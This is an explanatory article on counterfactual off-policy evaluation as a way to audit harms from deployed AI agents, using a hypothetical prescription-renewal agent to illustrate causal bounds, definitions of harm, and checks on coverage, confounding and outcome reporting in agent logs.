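# Counterfactual off-policy evaluation for auditing the harms of deployed agents

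## Agents, logs and the question of what would have happened

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using records produced by a different rule. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and is used where trying out the new rule would be too expensive or put someone at risk. Counterfactual off-policy evaluation is more ambitious because it estimates what would have happened in a particular recorded case under the new rule. Researchers have applied off-policy evaluation to online advertising, search engines and medicine, and interest has since spread to AI agents, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines as systems that plan and act towards goals with limited human input.

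One deployed agent is Doctronic, an AI system through which patients in Utah have been able to renew about 190 medicines since January 2026. Doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. It received 2,317 requests between January and September and completed fewer than 600. The company reports no adverse events, but the state's medical board wants the pilot halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026).

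Now imagine a similar but hypothetical agent that has run for many months and renewed tens of thousands of prescriptions. Some patients ended up in hospital soon after a renewal. The operator proposes a change: whenever the patient's last blood test is more than a year old, the agent will refer the request to a clinician instead of renewing it. An auditor has the logs of the old version, and nobody has yet run the new one. One of the logged episodes looks like this:

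| Step | What the agent observed | What the agent did | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug; last blood test 14 months ago | Asked about other medicines and new symptoms | 0 |
| 2 | Patient reports neither | Renewed for 90 days | 0 |
| 3 | Hospital record, five weeks later: dangerously high potassium, a known side effect | Closed the episode | 1 |

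### What a log contains

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far. The old version of the renewal agent is the logged policy, because it produced the logs, and the proposed version is the alternative policy. For an agent built on a language model, the policy includes both the model and the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and feedback loops around the model, so rewording a prompt or adding a filter makes a new policy even if the model stays the same.

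The whole table is a trajectory, which is the ordered record of observations, actions and outcomes in one episode. In reinforcement learning, each step has a reward, and the goal is to find policies that earn a higher total reward. An audit can use the same methods with a harm score in place of the reward, in which case lower totals are better.

What the agent observed is not the whole of the patient's situation. Her kidneys may have weakened since the last test, or she may take a potassium supplement that she forgot to mention. The full situation is the state. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, plus chance, and the agent sees the state. In a partially observed one the agent sees only an observation that the state gives rise to, and it has to act on the history of observations and actions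 so far. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use this second model for language-model agents. Because the agent never sees the state, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ splits into a part for the agent and a part for the environment:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]\times\Big[\int \mu(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\mathcal{E}(o_t\mid s_t)\,ds_{1:T+1}\Big]$$

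Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, $\mathcal{E}$ gives the chance of observation $o_t$ in state $s_t$, $\pi$ gives the chance of action $a_t$ after history $h_t$, and $P$ gives the chance of the next state. The integral averages over the unobserved states. Only the first bracket changes when the operator swaps one policy for another. The second describes the environment (the patients, drugs and hospitals), and off-policy evaluation is possible because the old logs carry information about it. Off-policy evaluation estimates the average total score, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}[R(\tau)]$, for a policy that did not generate the data.

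Real logs are messier than the table above. Liu and colleagues traced one from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, in which the model gave an instruction to go to the garbage can. The agent was already there, so the instruction matched no valid command, and the logging software replaced it with the nearest match, "go to cabinet 1". The environment then responded to the cabinet command. An evaluator who treated the model's output as the action would wrongly attribute that response to the garbage can instruction. Because agents combine models with filters and parsing code, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping separate activity logs for each component. Scores can also mislead. In a simulated web shop, an agent bought a shirt from a listing that offered neither the colour nor the size specified in its instructions, and the shop's formula awarded it 0.727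 out of 1.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

An auditor can use the renewal logs to study three different questions. How often did patients with an old blood test end up in hospital after a renewal? How often would patients end up in hospital if the new policy handled next year's requests? And would the patient in the table have stayed out of hospital if the agent had referred her? These questions correspond to the three levels that Pearl (2018) describes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining).

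We can answer the question about seeing by counting. In Pearl's notation the answer is $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of outcome $y$ among cases where $x$ occurred. This probability does not by itself give the effect of a policy. If the old agent tended to refer patients who sounded ill and renew for those who sounded well, the referred patients may have had more hospital stays than the others even though referral protected them.

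What would happen on average under the new policy is an interventional quantity, $P(y\mid do(x))$, where "do" means that someone sets $x$ rather than just observing it. A randomised experiment can measure it. Logs can sometimes replace the experiment, if the old policy made the relevant choices often enough and for reasons that the logs record.

The question about the single patient concerns a counterfactual quantity, $P(y_x\mid x',y')$, which is the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ under action $x$, given that the action was in fact $x'$ and the outcome $y'$. Even a perfect experiment is not enough to determine it, because, as Pearl points out, nobody can observe how people who received a drug would have fared without it. The comparison group in an experiment is made up of other patients. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states the general rule that each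 step up the ladder requires strictly stronger assumptions or data. The answer for this patient can also differ from the answer for the policy as a whole, since the new policy might halve the number of hospital stays and still have made no difference to this patient.

### Replaying an episode with the same luck

To reason about one patient, an auditor needs a model in which "the same patient on the same day, but with a referral" has a definite meaning. A structural causal model provides this by writing every variable as a fixed function of its direct causes and a noise term, $X_i=f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i,U_i)$, where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes and $U_i$ for every other influence. Only the noise terms are random, so once they have values, the functions determine everything else. Running a different policy means replacing only the function that produces actions. *Woulda, Coulda,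 Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) shows that any partially observed decision process can be written in this form.

Their example is Alice, who chose between two job offers and now wonders how the other job would have gone. The noise term represents the working conditions at both firms, which didn't depend on her choice. From what she has learned since, she can infer something about those conditions and use it to work out what would have happened had she taken the other offer.

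The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction: infer the noise from what happened, change the action, and recompute the outcome with the inferred noise held fixed. Take the renewal patient, and suppose a large experiment has shown that 10% of patients with records like hers go to hospital after a renewal and 6% after a referral. (A referral can do harm too, for instance by leaving someone without tablets for a week.) With two actions and two outcomes, the noise can only sort patients into four kinds. Here are two ways of dividing them up, both of which fit the experiment exactly:

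| Kind of patient | Noise model A | Noise model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital only after a renewal | 4% | 10% |
| Hospital only after a referral | 0% | 6% |
| Hospital either way | 6% | 0% |
| Hospital neither way | 90% | 84% |

The patient had a renewal and went to hospital, so she must be one of the kinds of patient in the top row or the third row. Under model A, these make up 4% and 6% of patients, so the probability that she belongs to the top row is 40%. Under model B, it is 100%. If we change the action to a referral and recompute the outcome, she avoids the hospital stay with probability 40% under model A and 100% under model B.

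Both models predict the same 10% and 6%, so no amount of data on these actions and outcomes can distinguish them. Balke and Pearl (2013) made this point in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a 1994 conference paper that went online in 2013. In their example, Bob goes to a party nine times out of ten if Ann goes, and stays away nine times out of ten if she stays away. Tonight both are absent, and we want the probability that Bob would have come if Ann had. If illness and deadlines explain his exceptions, it is 90%. If he breaks the pattern only when he is angry with Ann, and then does the opposite of what she does, their joint absence proves that he is not angry, and the probability is 100%. They conclude that without knowledge of the mechanism, the probability of a counterfactual can only be bounded. In the renewal example, the bounds are 40% and 100%, because the two models happen to be the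 extreme cases.

Longer episodes work the same way, with noise terms for every step. The reconstructed trajectory matches the log until the alternative policy picks a different action. After that, the observations may differ, and so may every later action that depends on them.

### From malpractice law to debugging a treatment policy

Courts routinely ask questions of this kind. In a US malpractice suit, the patient has to show that the doctor's breach of duty caused the injury. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* (Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual test, which is that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach. An English judge applied the same test after a night-watchman with arsenic poisoning died in 1966, hours after a hospital had sent him home unexamined. The hospital had failed in its duty, but it was not liable because there was little or no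 chance that an antidote would have reached him in time. In civil courts, as Pearl states the rule, it is enough that the injury would more likely than not have been absent without the breach. The renewal patient's case meets that standard under one of the two noise models but not under the other.

Balke and Pearl already had product-liability suits in mind as an application. Reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea later, at first to get better estimates of average performance. Buesing and colleagues, then at DeepMind, relied on the mathematical fact that, if the model is right, averaging counterfactual outcomes over all logged episodes gives the interventional quantity. They tested the approach on a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which each tile had a 90% chance of appearing empty at any moment. A learned level generator often produced unsolvable levels, and policy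 evaluations based on it had large errors. When the researchers instead inferred the actual level from all 50 steps of a logged episode and replayed it with the new policy, the evaluations were accurate.

The conditions were favourable because the researchers gave the model the true rules of the game and, during training, the hidden levels. Once the level is fixed, the game involves no further chance, so they never had to choose between noise models like A and B. The paper also helps clarify the term "counterfactual policy evaluation". Much earlier work with that name only reweights logged episodes to estimate an average, without inferring any noise, so it is interventional in the terms used here.

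In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) focus on individual episodes. They begin with a patient who dies in hospital and the "but for" test, then ask whether a learned treatment policy would have killed patients who lived under their physicians' care, or saved some who died. They propose using the answers for debugging. A program reconstructs every logged episode under the new policy and selects those where the outcome changes most, and a clinician checks these against the patients' charts.

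Oberst and Sontag tried this on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 1,000 logged patients. The logged policy was close to optimal by design. The alternative policy was worse, because it came from a model that lacked two variables, glucose level and diabetes status. Two standard estimates from the logs nevertheless rated it as better. So did the average of the counterfactual reconstructions, which relied on the same faulty model and on a particular noise model, the Gumbel-max model, for the transitions between states. But the reconstructions had the advantage that a person could inspect them. About 10% of the logged patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the alternative policy. In the case that Oberst and Sontag examine in detail, that policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously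 low. The model had no glucose reading, and it had learned that patients whose other vital signs are normal usually go home once treatment stops.

### The disagreement over what logs can support

Researchers draw different lessons from results like these, and Liu and colleagues are among the more optimistic. They train a world model, a learned simulator of how the environment responds, on logged trajectories alone, and present it as a practical way to evaluate a new language-model agent without running it. Much of their evidence concerns ranking. On a question-answering task they compared five versions of an agent, each more random than the last, and the estimated order almost matched the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the estimated scores were much too high, ranging from 0.36 to 0.51 when the true ones ranged from 0.07 to 0.17. Such estimates may be good enough for choosing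 between two agents, but an auditor who has to say how many people a policy would harm also needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

Oberst and Sontag are more guarded. In their sepsis example, the logs gave a misleading average because they omitted an important variable, which more episodes of the same kind would not have supplied. They are even more cautious about single episodes, because data cannot test the choice of noise model. They treat a reconstruction as a reason to open a patient's chart and do not claim that it settles what would have happened. Buesing and colleagues are hopeful where the rules of the environment are known, but they name a risk that matters for audits. If the noise is inferred poorly, a bad outcome that the environment produced can be attributed to the agent's action, which makes the alternative look safer than it is.

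Language-model agents add a difficulty that the hospital and puzzle examples don't have. A sepsis policy chooses from a short list of treatments, but a language-model agent's actions are often only implicit in the text it produces, as Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. Existing methods hold the noise fixed word-piece by word-piece. The researchers consider this often inadequate for agents and propose reasoning about higher-level features of the action instead.

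## Deciding which harm question to ask

Suppose the renewal agent has handled 100,000 requests, each from a different patient, and 2% of them ended in a hospital stay. The auditor estimates that the rate under the alternative policy would have been 1%. For now, treat both figures as exact. The operator can correctly say that the alternative would prevent a net 1,000 hospital stays. But the two rates don't show whether the 1,000 patients who would go to hospital under the alternative are among the 2,000 who did under the old policy. Some may be patients the old agent served well, who would go without tablets for a week if they were referred.

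An auditor might want any of four quantities. In the table, $Y_L$ and $Y_A$ are the harm scores (0 or 1) that the same patient's episode would have under the logged policy and the alternative policy. $X$ is what the log records about the patient beforehand.

| Quantity | In symbols | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average harm | $\mathbb{E}[Y_A]-\mathbb{E}[Y_L]$ | Interventional |
| Change in average harm within a subgroup | $\mathbb{E}[Y_A\mid X=x]-\mathbb{E}[Y_L\mid X=x]$ | Interventional |
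| Share of people whom the switch harms | $P(Y_L=0,\,Y_A=1)$ | Counterfactual |
| Chance that a patient harmed in the logs would have escaped | $P(Y_A=0\mid Y_L=1,\text{ the logged episode})$ | Counterfactual |

An experiment that randomly assigned patients to the two versions of the agent could measure both changes in average harm. It could not directly measure the share of people harmed or the chance of escape, which are counterfactual. The share matters to someone deciding whether to switch, and the chance of escape matters to a patient with a complaint.

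### From two averages to a range

The averages do set limits on the counterfactual quantities. Let $n$ be the number of patients whom the switch harms, meaning that they stay out of hospital under the logged policy and go in under the alternative. The totals then determine every other cell:

| | Harmed under the alternative | Unharmed under the alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmed under the logged policy** | 1,000 − $n$ | 1,000 + $n$ | 2,000 |
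| **Unharmed under the logged policy** | $n$ | 98,000 − $n$ | 98,000 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

No cell can be negative, so $n$ is at least 0, and the top left cell limits it to at most 1,000. If $n$ is 0, the new policy spares half of the patients whom the old one harmed and hurts nobody else. If $n$ is 1,000, it spares all 2,000 but sends 1,000 other people to hospital. The averages are the same in both cases, and so is the net number of people spared, since $(1{,}000+n)-n$ is always 1,000.

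Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the general version. He calls the share of people whom a change harms the "fraction negatively affected" and points out that a change with no average effect can still have a large one. If half of a website's users click on both the old and the new design, the redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have won over one half of the users and lost the other. Write $m_L(X)$ and $m_A(X)$ for the risk of harm under each policy among people with record $X$. For a complete switch from one option to another, the fraction lies between

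$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;m_A(X)-m_L(X)\}\big]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{m_A(X),\;1-m_L(X)\}\big].$$

Kallus proves that these bounds are the tightest possible, so collecting more records of the same kind will not narrow the range. The bounds give a single value for the fraction only if, for practically every kind of patient, the two policies do the same thing or the outcome of one of the options is certain. These results assume that the records capture everything that influenced both the old agent's choices and the outcomes.

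What does narrow the range is knowing more about each patient. Suppose the renewal logs also show whether the patient lives near a clinic:

| Patients | Number | Harmed, logged policy | Harmed, alternative | Harmed by the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent blood test | 60,000 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Old blood test, clinic nearby | 35,000 | 1,350 | 250 | 0 to 250 |
| Old blood test, no clinic nearby | 5,000 | 50 | 150 | 100 to 150 |
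| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 to 400 |

Both versions of the agent do the same thing for patients who have had a recent test, so the switch harms none of them. That alone lowers the upper limit from 1,000 to 400. The lower limit rises because remote patients do worse on average under the new policy, so the switch must harm at least 100 of them, however their outcomes under the two policies are paired. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would have missed this harm, although finding it requires no counterfactual assumptions.

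### When a bad outcome counts as harm

So far "harm" has meant a hospital stay, but a stay alone doesn't show that the agent harmed the patient, because she might have ended up in hospital anyway. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% and leaves the others as they were, so 80% survive. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. The survival rates are equal, but half of the people the drastic treatment kills would have recovered without treatment. It therefore harms 10% of patients, while the gentle one harms nobody.

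Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action $\bar a$. If the agent took action $a$ in context $x$ and the outcome was $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\},$$

where $U$ measures how well off the person is. The sum runs over every outcome $y^*$ that the default action might have led to, and counts only those in which the person would have been better off. Benefit has the mirror-image definition. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected gain over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. If we take the logged policy as the default in the renewal example, the benefit is $1{,}000+n$ people and the harm is $n$.

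Calculating $h$ requires a structural causal model, so the result depends on that model's assumptions. In a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole built from trial data, Richens and colleagues found that lowering the dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement by only 2%. But the 90% depends on assuming that the random terms for a given patient would have the same values at any dose, which the trials could not test. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies the same idea of harm to an AI system's internal model of the world. Such a system could correctly predict the effects of every action and still calculate a different value for harm than the auditor does.

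Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a yes-or-no definition and replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being $d$ that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if

- the actual outcome $o$ is worse than the default, $u(o)<d$, and
- taking this action rather than some other one caused $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$, so that $u(o)<u(o')$.

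"Caused" has a broader meaning here than in the "but for" test from malpractice law. Beckers and colleagues also let the person applying the test keep some other facts as they actually were, which matters when a second cause would have produced the harm if the first had not.

### A gift withheld and a second robber

Philosophers have long used a story about golf clubs to test definitions of harm. Alice considers giving Bob a set of clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, so simply comparing outcomes implies that Alice harmed him, but most people would say that she only failed to help. The definitions from Richens and colleagues and from Beckers and colleagues both avoid this result by their choice of baseline. Richens and colleagues use a default action, which here is not giving the clubs. Alice did exactly that, so the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues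 use a default utility, which here is Bob's utility without the clubs, and he is no worse off than that.

Both verdicts reverse if the background changes. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default action is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them is harmful. Beckers and colleagues give a different example, in which a golfer has bought his caddie new clubs every season and the caddie has come to expect them. They make the same point about a diner who leaves no tip. He harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but arguably not in European countries where nobody expects one.

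In the case with a backup cause, Alice steals Bob's clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the formula above gives zero harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues therefore give a second version of the formula that leaves out chosen causal routes. If we ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not stolen them, so Alice harmed him. Beckers and colleagues reach the same conclusion in an equivalent case by holding fixed that the backup cause never took effect.

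The renewal agent could easily produce a case like this. Suppose it renewed the drug for the patient with the 14-month-old blood test, and the clinician who would have received a referral would also have renewed it without ordering a test. Under the simple formula, with referral as the default, the agent did no harm, but it did if we hold fixed the fact that the clinician did not actually renew the drug. The simple formula is the right one for comparing policies, because a referral that ends in the same renewal prevents no hospital admissions. Someone assigning blame may well prefer the other answer.

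Richens and colleagues give a counterexample to the definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues. A soldier is drowning, and his officer does not attempt a rescue. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier, and a second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. Nothing the officer could do would have saved him. Yet if we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire, the rescue succeeds, so the definition counts the officer as having harmed him. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues have no rule for which causal routes to leave out, so a modeller can adjust the choice until the verdict looks right. This is a serious problem in an audit, where the operator has an interest in the verdict. Auditors who use either method should state which facts they hold fixed or which routes they leave out before looking at the cases.

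### Who sets the baseline

Beckers and colleagues also object to the use of a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and the harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case and choose no treatment as the default, because they are asking about the drug and not the doctor's conduct. Their definition permits this choice but does not require it, so an operator could name its own deployed policy as the default and would then never find that a logged action was harmful.

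The verdict also depends on which actions were available, so a default utility does not remove the problem. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse crash into a stationary car. If the only alternative was to do nothing, they say the car harmed the driver but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. The driver insists that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If we add that option to the model and accept his claim, the car strictly harmed him.

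An agent that acts over many steps needs a baseline for the whole trajectory. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) trained simulated vehicles with a penalty for harm relative to a default safe policy, such as braking. A vehicle incurs no penalty for a collision that the safe policy would not have prevented. They considered a default utility less suitable, because in practice someone would have to derive it from an analysis of everything the vehicle could do. They also explain that comparing averages was not enough, because a policy can match the safe one on average and still fail under road conditions that the safe one would have handled. They could rerun both policies under exactly the same conditions because the simulator gave them access to its random numbers, which an auditor with only logs does not have.

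The comparison can also start from either the new action or the default. Richens and colleagues start from what happened after an action and look back at the default, so applying their formula to a new system would mean deploying it first. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) start from the old logs, as an audit of an untried policy must. Their system gives a human expert a shortlist of possible answers and requires the expert to choose from it. It does harm when an expert who was right alone would have been wrong with the shortlist. They assume that an expert who was right alone would still be right with any shortlist that includes the right answer. Harm can then be counted from the experts' unaided work, as the number of cases in which the expert was right and the shortlist omits the right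 answer.

No experiment can confirm this assumption because it is itself counterfactual. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also use a weaker version about average success rates, which an experiment can check but which yields only a range. For the renewal agent, the corresponding strong assumption would be that a referral never puts anyone in hospital who would have stayed out with a renewal, which would make $n$ zero. The figures for remote patients contradict this, so data can sometimes refute an assumption of this kind.

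### Objections to asking the counterfactual question

Some statisticians think counterfactual harm should play no part in decisions. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call its use in choosing treatments "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, set out the objections in detail without endorsing either side. They contrast counterfactual harm with what they call interventionist harm, which means giving a patient the option with worse expected results for people who share the patient's relevant features.

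Their most striking objection is that avoiding counterfactual harm can lead to more deaths. In the renewal example, suppose $n$ is 1,000 and an auditor who takes "first, do no harm" seriously counts each new harm as heavily as three avoided ones. The switch avoids 2,000 hospital stays and causes 1,000, which count as 3,000. The auditor therefore rejects it, and 1,000 more people go to hospital than would have under the switch. If $n$ were 0, the same auditor would approve the switch, but the auditor cannot tell from the overall averages which case is true. If new and avoided harms count equally, $n$ cancels out and only the average matters.

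The other objections concern evidence. Nobody learns which kind of patient someone was, so nobody can check whether a policy achieved its counterfactual aim. When only a range is available, someone has to choose a rule for acting on it, such as preparing for the worst case or minimising the largest possible regret, and different rules can lead to different policies. Sarvet and Stensrud also argue that malpractice law does not need counterfactuals, but they read the law as requiring certainty that the treatment made the difference. Their argument fails under the much less strict "more likely than not" standard that Pearl describes.

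Richens and colleagues argue that agents need counterfactuals. They prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only contexts, actions and outcomes will fail after some change in the environment. An agent that maximises it may then choose one action when another would do less harm and serve the user at least as well. But "harm" in this theorem means counterfactual harm, so the result is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects that concept. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) takes up the more basic task of finding axioms for decisions based on counterfactual utility.

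Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl replied to Sarvet and Stensrud with an example in which, they said, only a counterfactual analysis could detect the danger. In a trial, a treatment lowered men's death rate by 28 percentage points. Combining the trial with records of men who had chosen for themselves whether to take the treatment, Mueller and Pearl calculated that 21% of all men would die if treated but live if untreated. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, showed that ordinary averages from the same data also reveal the problem. The treatment lowers the death rate by 70 points among men who would have chosen it and raises it by 70 points among those who would have declined. These effects average to the trial's 28-point reduction if 30% of the men would have declined, and a 70-point increase among that 30% accounts for the 21%.

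They also proved that, in settings like this one, the data are enough to prove some counterfactual harm exactly when they are enough to prove that the treatment is worse on average for those who would have chosen it or for those who would have declined it. An auditor with both a randomised trial and ordinary logs from the same population could use the same method by treating the old agent's choice as a further fact about the patient.

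The theorem only partly settles the dispute, because it covers whether harm occurs but not how much. Once the renewal logs record who lives near a clinic, both kinds of analysis show that the switch harms some remote patients. The total could still be anywhere from 100 to 400, and an auditor who gives extra weight to new harms needs to know where in that range it falls.

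## Checking whether the logs can answer it

So far we have assumed the 1% rate of hospital stays under the alternative policy. In a real audit, the auditor has to estimate it from the logs. The new version of the renewal agent refers all 40,000 patients with an old blood test, but nobody has run it, so the auditor can learn what a referral does only from patients the old agent referred. That works if five conditions hold. The auditor should check them before calculating anything, because the estimate alone won't show whether the logs were suitable.

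### Actions the old agent never took

The logged policy $\pi_L$ must sometimes take each action that the alternative policy $\pi_A$ might take in the same circumstances. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) states this condition, called coverage or overlap, as $\pi_L(a\mid h)>0$ whenever $\pi_A(a\mid h)>0$, at every step and for almost every history $h$. If the old agent always renewed prescriptions for patients with an old blood test, the logs contain no cases where it referred them instead, and any estimate of what referral would have done is an extrapolation from other patients.

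Thin coverage is harder to spot than no coverage. Suppose the old agent referred 2,000 of the 40,000 people, a random 5%, and 250 of those referred live far from a clinic. If 3% of remote patients go to hospital after a referral, the auditor will find about seven or eight such cases. The conclusion that the switch harms remote patients would depend on those few people.

Longer episodes make this worse, because the logs must cover whole sequences of actions. If the old policy picks the new policy's action with probability 0.85 at each step, about 44% of five-step episodes match the new policy throughout, 20% of ten-step episodes do, and less than 1% of thirty-step episodes do. Namkoong and colleagues found that coverage became a problem beyond ten steps in their work with simulated patients. Auditors often express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted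 episodes that would give as much information as the usable data.

If an agent always picks its most likely output, its logs have no coverage wherever the two policies disagree. Its operator can fix this for future logs by referring a small random share of requests.

### Probabilities and outcomes

The auditor divides the outcomes of the 2,000 referred patients by the probability of a referral, so that they stand for all 40,000. At 5%, each patient counts as 20, so 20 hospital stays among them become an estimated 400. If the log wrongly lists the probability as 10%, the estimate falls to 200. A software agent can record the probability when it acts, but doctors don't write down their probability of choosing a treatment, so researchers have to estimate it from past decisions. Namkoong and colleagues note that errors in those estimates can bias the result.

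The recorded outcomes need checking too. The patient in the first example went to hospital five weeks after her renewal, so an audit that stopped following patients after 30 days would have given her episode a harm score of 0. If such omissions affect both actions equally, the comparison between policies at least keeps its direction. But reporting may depend on the action. For example, 2% of patients might go to hospital whether the agent renews or refers. If clinicians hear about 90% of the stays among patients referred to them, but the operator hears about only 45% of the others, the log will show a rate of 1.8% after a referral and 0.9% after a renewal. Referrals will then appear to double the risk.

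A log should therefore distinguish patients who stayed well from patients nobody followed up. The makers of Doctronic report no adverse events, but we can't judge that report without knowing how they would have learned of any. An auditor can reduce the problem by checking hospital records for a random sample of patients, chosen regardless of what the agent did, and by excluding episodes too recent for the harm to have appeared.

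### Causes missing from the log

Even accurate records can mislead if the agent or a person acted on something that the log omits. This cannot happen if the action depends only on the recorded context and perhaps on randomness independent of everything else, a condition Taufiq (2024) states in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*. When a cause missing from the logs influences both the action and the outcome, the problem is called unmeasured confounding. In an example from emergency medicine by Namkoong and colleagues, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, while also making the illness more dangerous. Because the hospital's data do not record the heart failure, an analysis would attribute some of the harm it caused to the delay.

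The renewal agent could have the same problem if a clinician phoned each patient and then decided between renewal and referral, and nobody logged the call. Take 10,000 patients with identical records, of whom 2,000 sound unwell on the phone:

| | Sound unwell (2,000) | Sound well (8,000) | In the log | True rate if all 10,000 had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share referred | 50% | 20% | 26% | |
| Hospital stay after a renewal | 20% | 2% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
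| Hospital stay after a referral | 10% | 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

Referral halves the risk for both kinds of patient, but it appears useless in the log because the clinician referred sicker patients more often. A larger log would give the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval. Kallus and Zhou (2020) warn in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that unchecked confounding may hide the harm a policy does. No statistical test on the log can determine whether this has happened, because observational data cannot test a limit on unmeasured confounding, as Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) point out in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*.

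### People who respond to the new policy

Off-policy evaluation also assumes that the new policy will apply to the same kinds of people, behaving in the same way, as the old one did. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how this assumption fails when people respond to the policy. When a bank changes its lending policy, customers may change their finances to qualify. If a university gives more weight to a standardised test, applicants may put more effort into it. An evaluation that uses data from the old applicants then estimates the new policy's value for a different population from the one it will serve.

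Patients would react to the renewal agent's new rule too. Once they learn that an old blood test leads to a referral, some will get a new one, which may be what the operator wants. Others may invent a recent test date or buy their tablets elsewhere. Nobody had a reason to lie about the date under the old policy, so the old logs cannot show how many would under the new one.

Vo and colleagues propose that the bank collect different data. It would give each rejected applicant a personal list of possible changes, with the chance of approval after each one, let the applicant try again, and store the details from both attempts. Two applicants who started out very differently can look the same after making changes, and only their original details help predict how they would respond to another policy. The method assumes that applicants consider only the listed changes and that how strongly the difficulty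 of a change deters them follows a particular statistical distribution. An auditor who receives ordinary logs after the fact will seldom have the original details.

A new policy can also change the environment by crowding it. Namkoong and colleagues assume that one episode does not affect another, which is reasonable for 2,000 referrals. If the new policy makes 40,000, patients may wait a month for an appointment instead of a few days, and more of them will run out of tablets. The logged referrals only show what happened when the service could keep up with demand.

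### Why an agent's log can be better than a hospital's

Unmeasured confounding is hard to rule out in a hospital because doctors see and hear things that nobody writes down. A language model receives only the text that the software gives it. It calculates a probability for each possible next word-piece, and a random number determines which one it produces. If the log contains the complete text, the action depends only on recorded information and independent sampling noise, which is the condition Taufiq states.

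This holds even when important facts are missing from the log. The patient in the earlier example may have forgotten to mention a potassium supplement. The supplement would raise her risk of a hospital stay, but it could influence the agent only through what she typed, which is all in the log. A fact hidden from both the agent and the log therefore does not confound the comparison. This makes an auditor's job much easier, because the remaining work is checking software rather than guessing what a doctor was thinking.

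This advantage is easily lost, though. Namkoong and colleagues observe that even automated policies at technology companies depend on features that nobody logs. With an agent, the most likely source of unlogged information is a person. In the Utah pilot, for instance, doctors check the early requests before any renewal goes out. If a log of such a system contained only the final decision, the logged policy would be that of the agent and the doctor together, and the doctor's reasons would be missing from the log, like the phone call in the table above.

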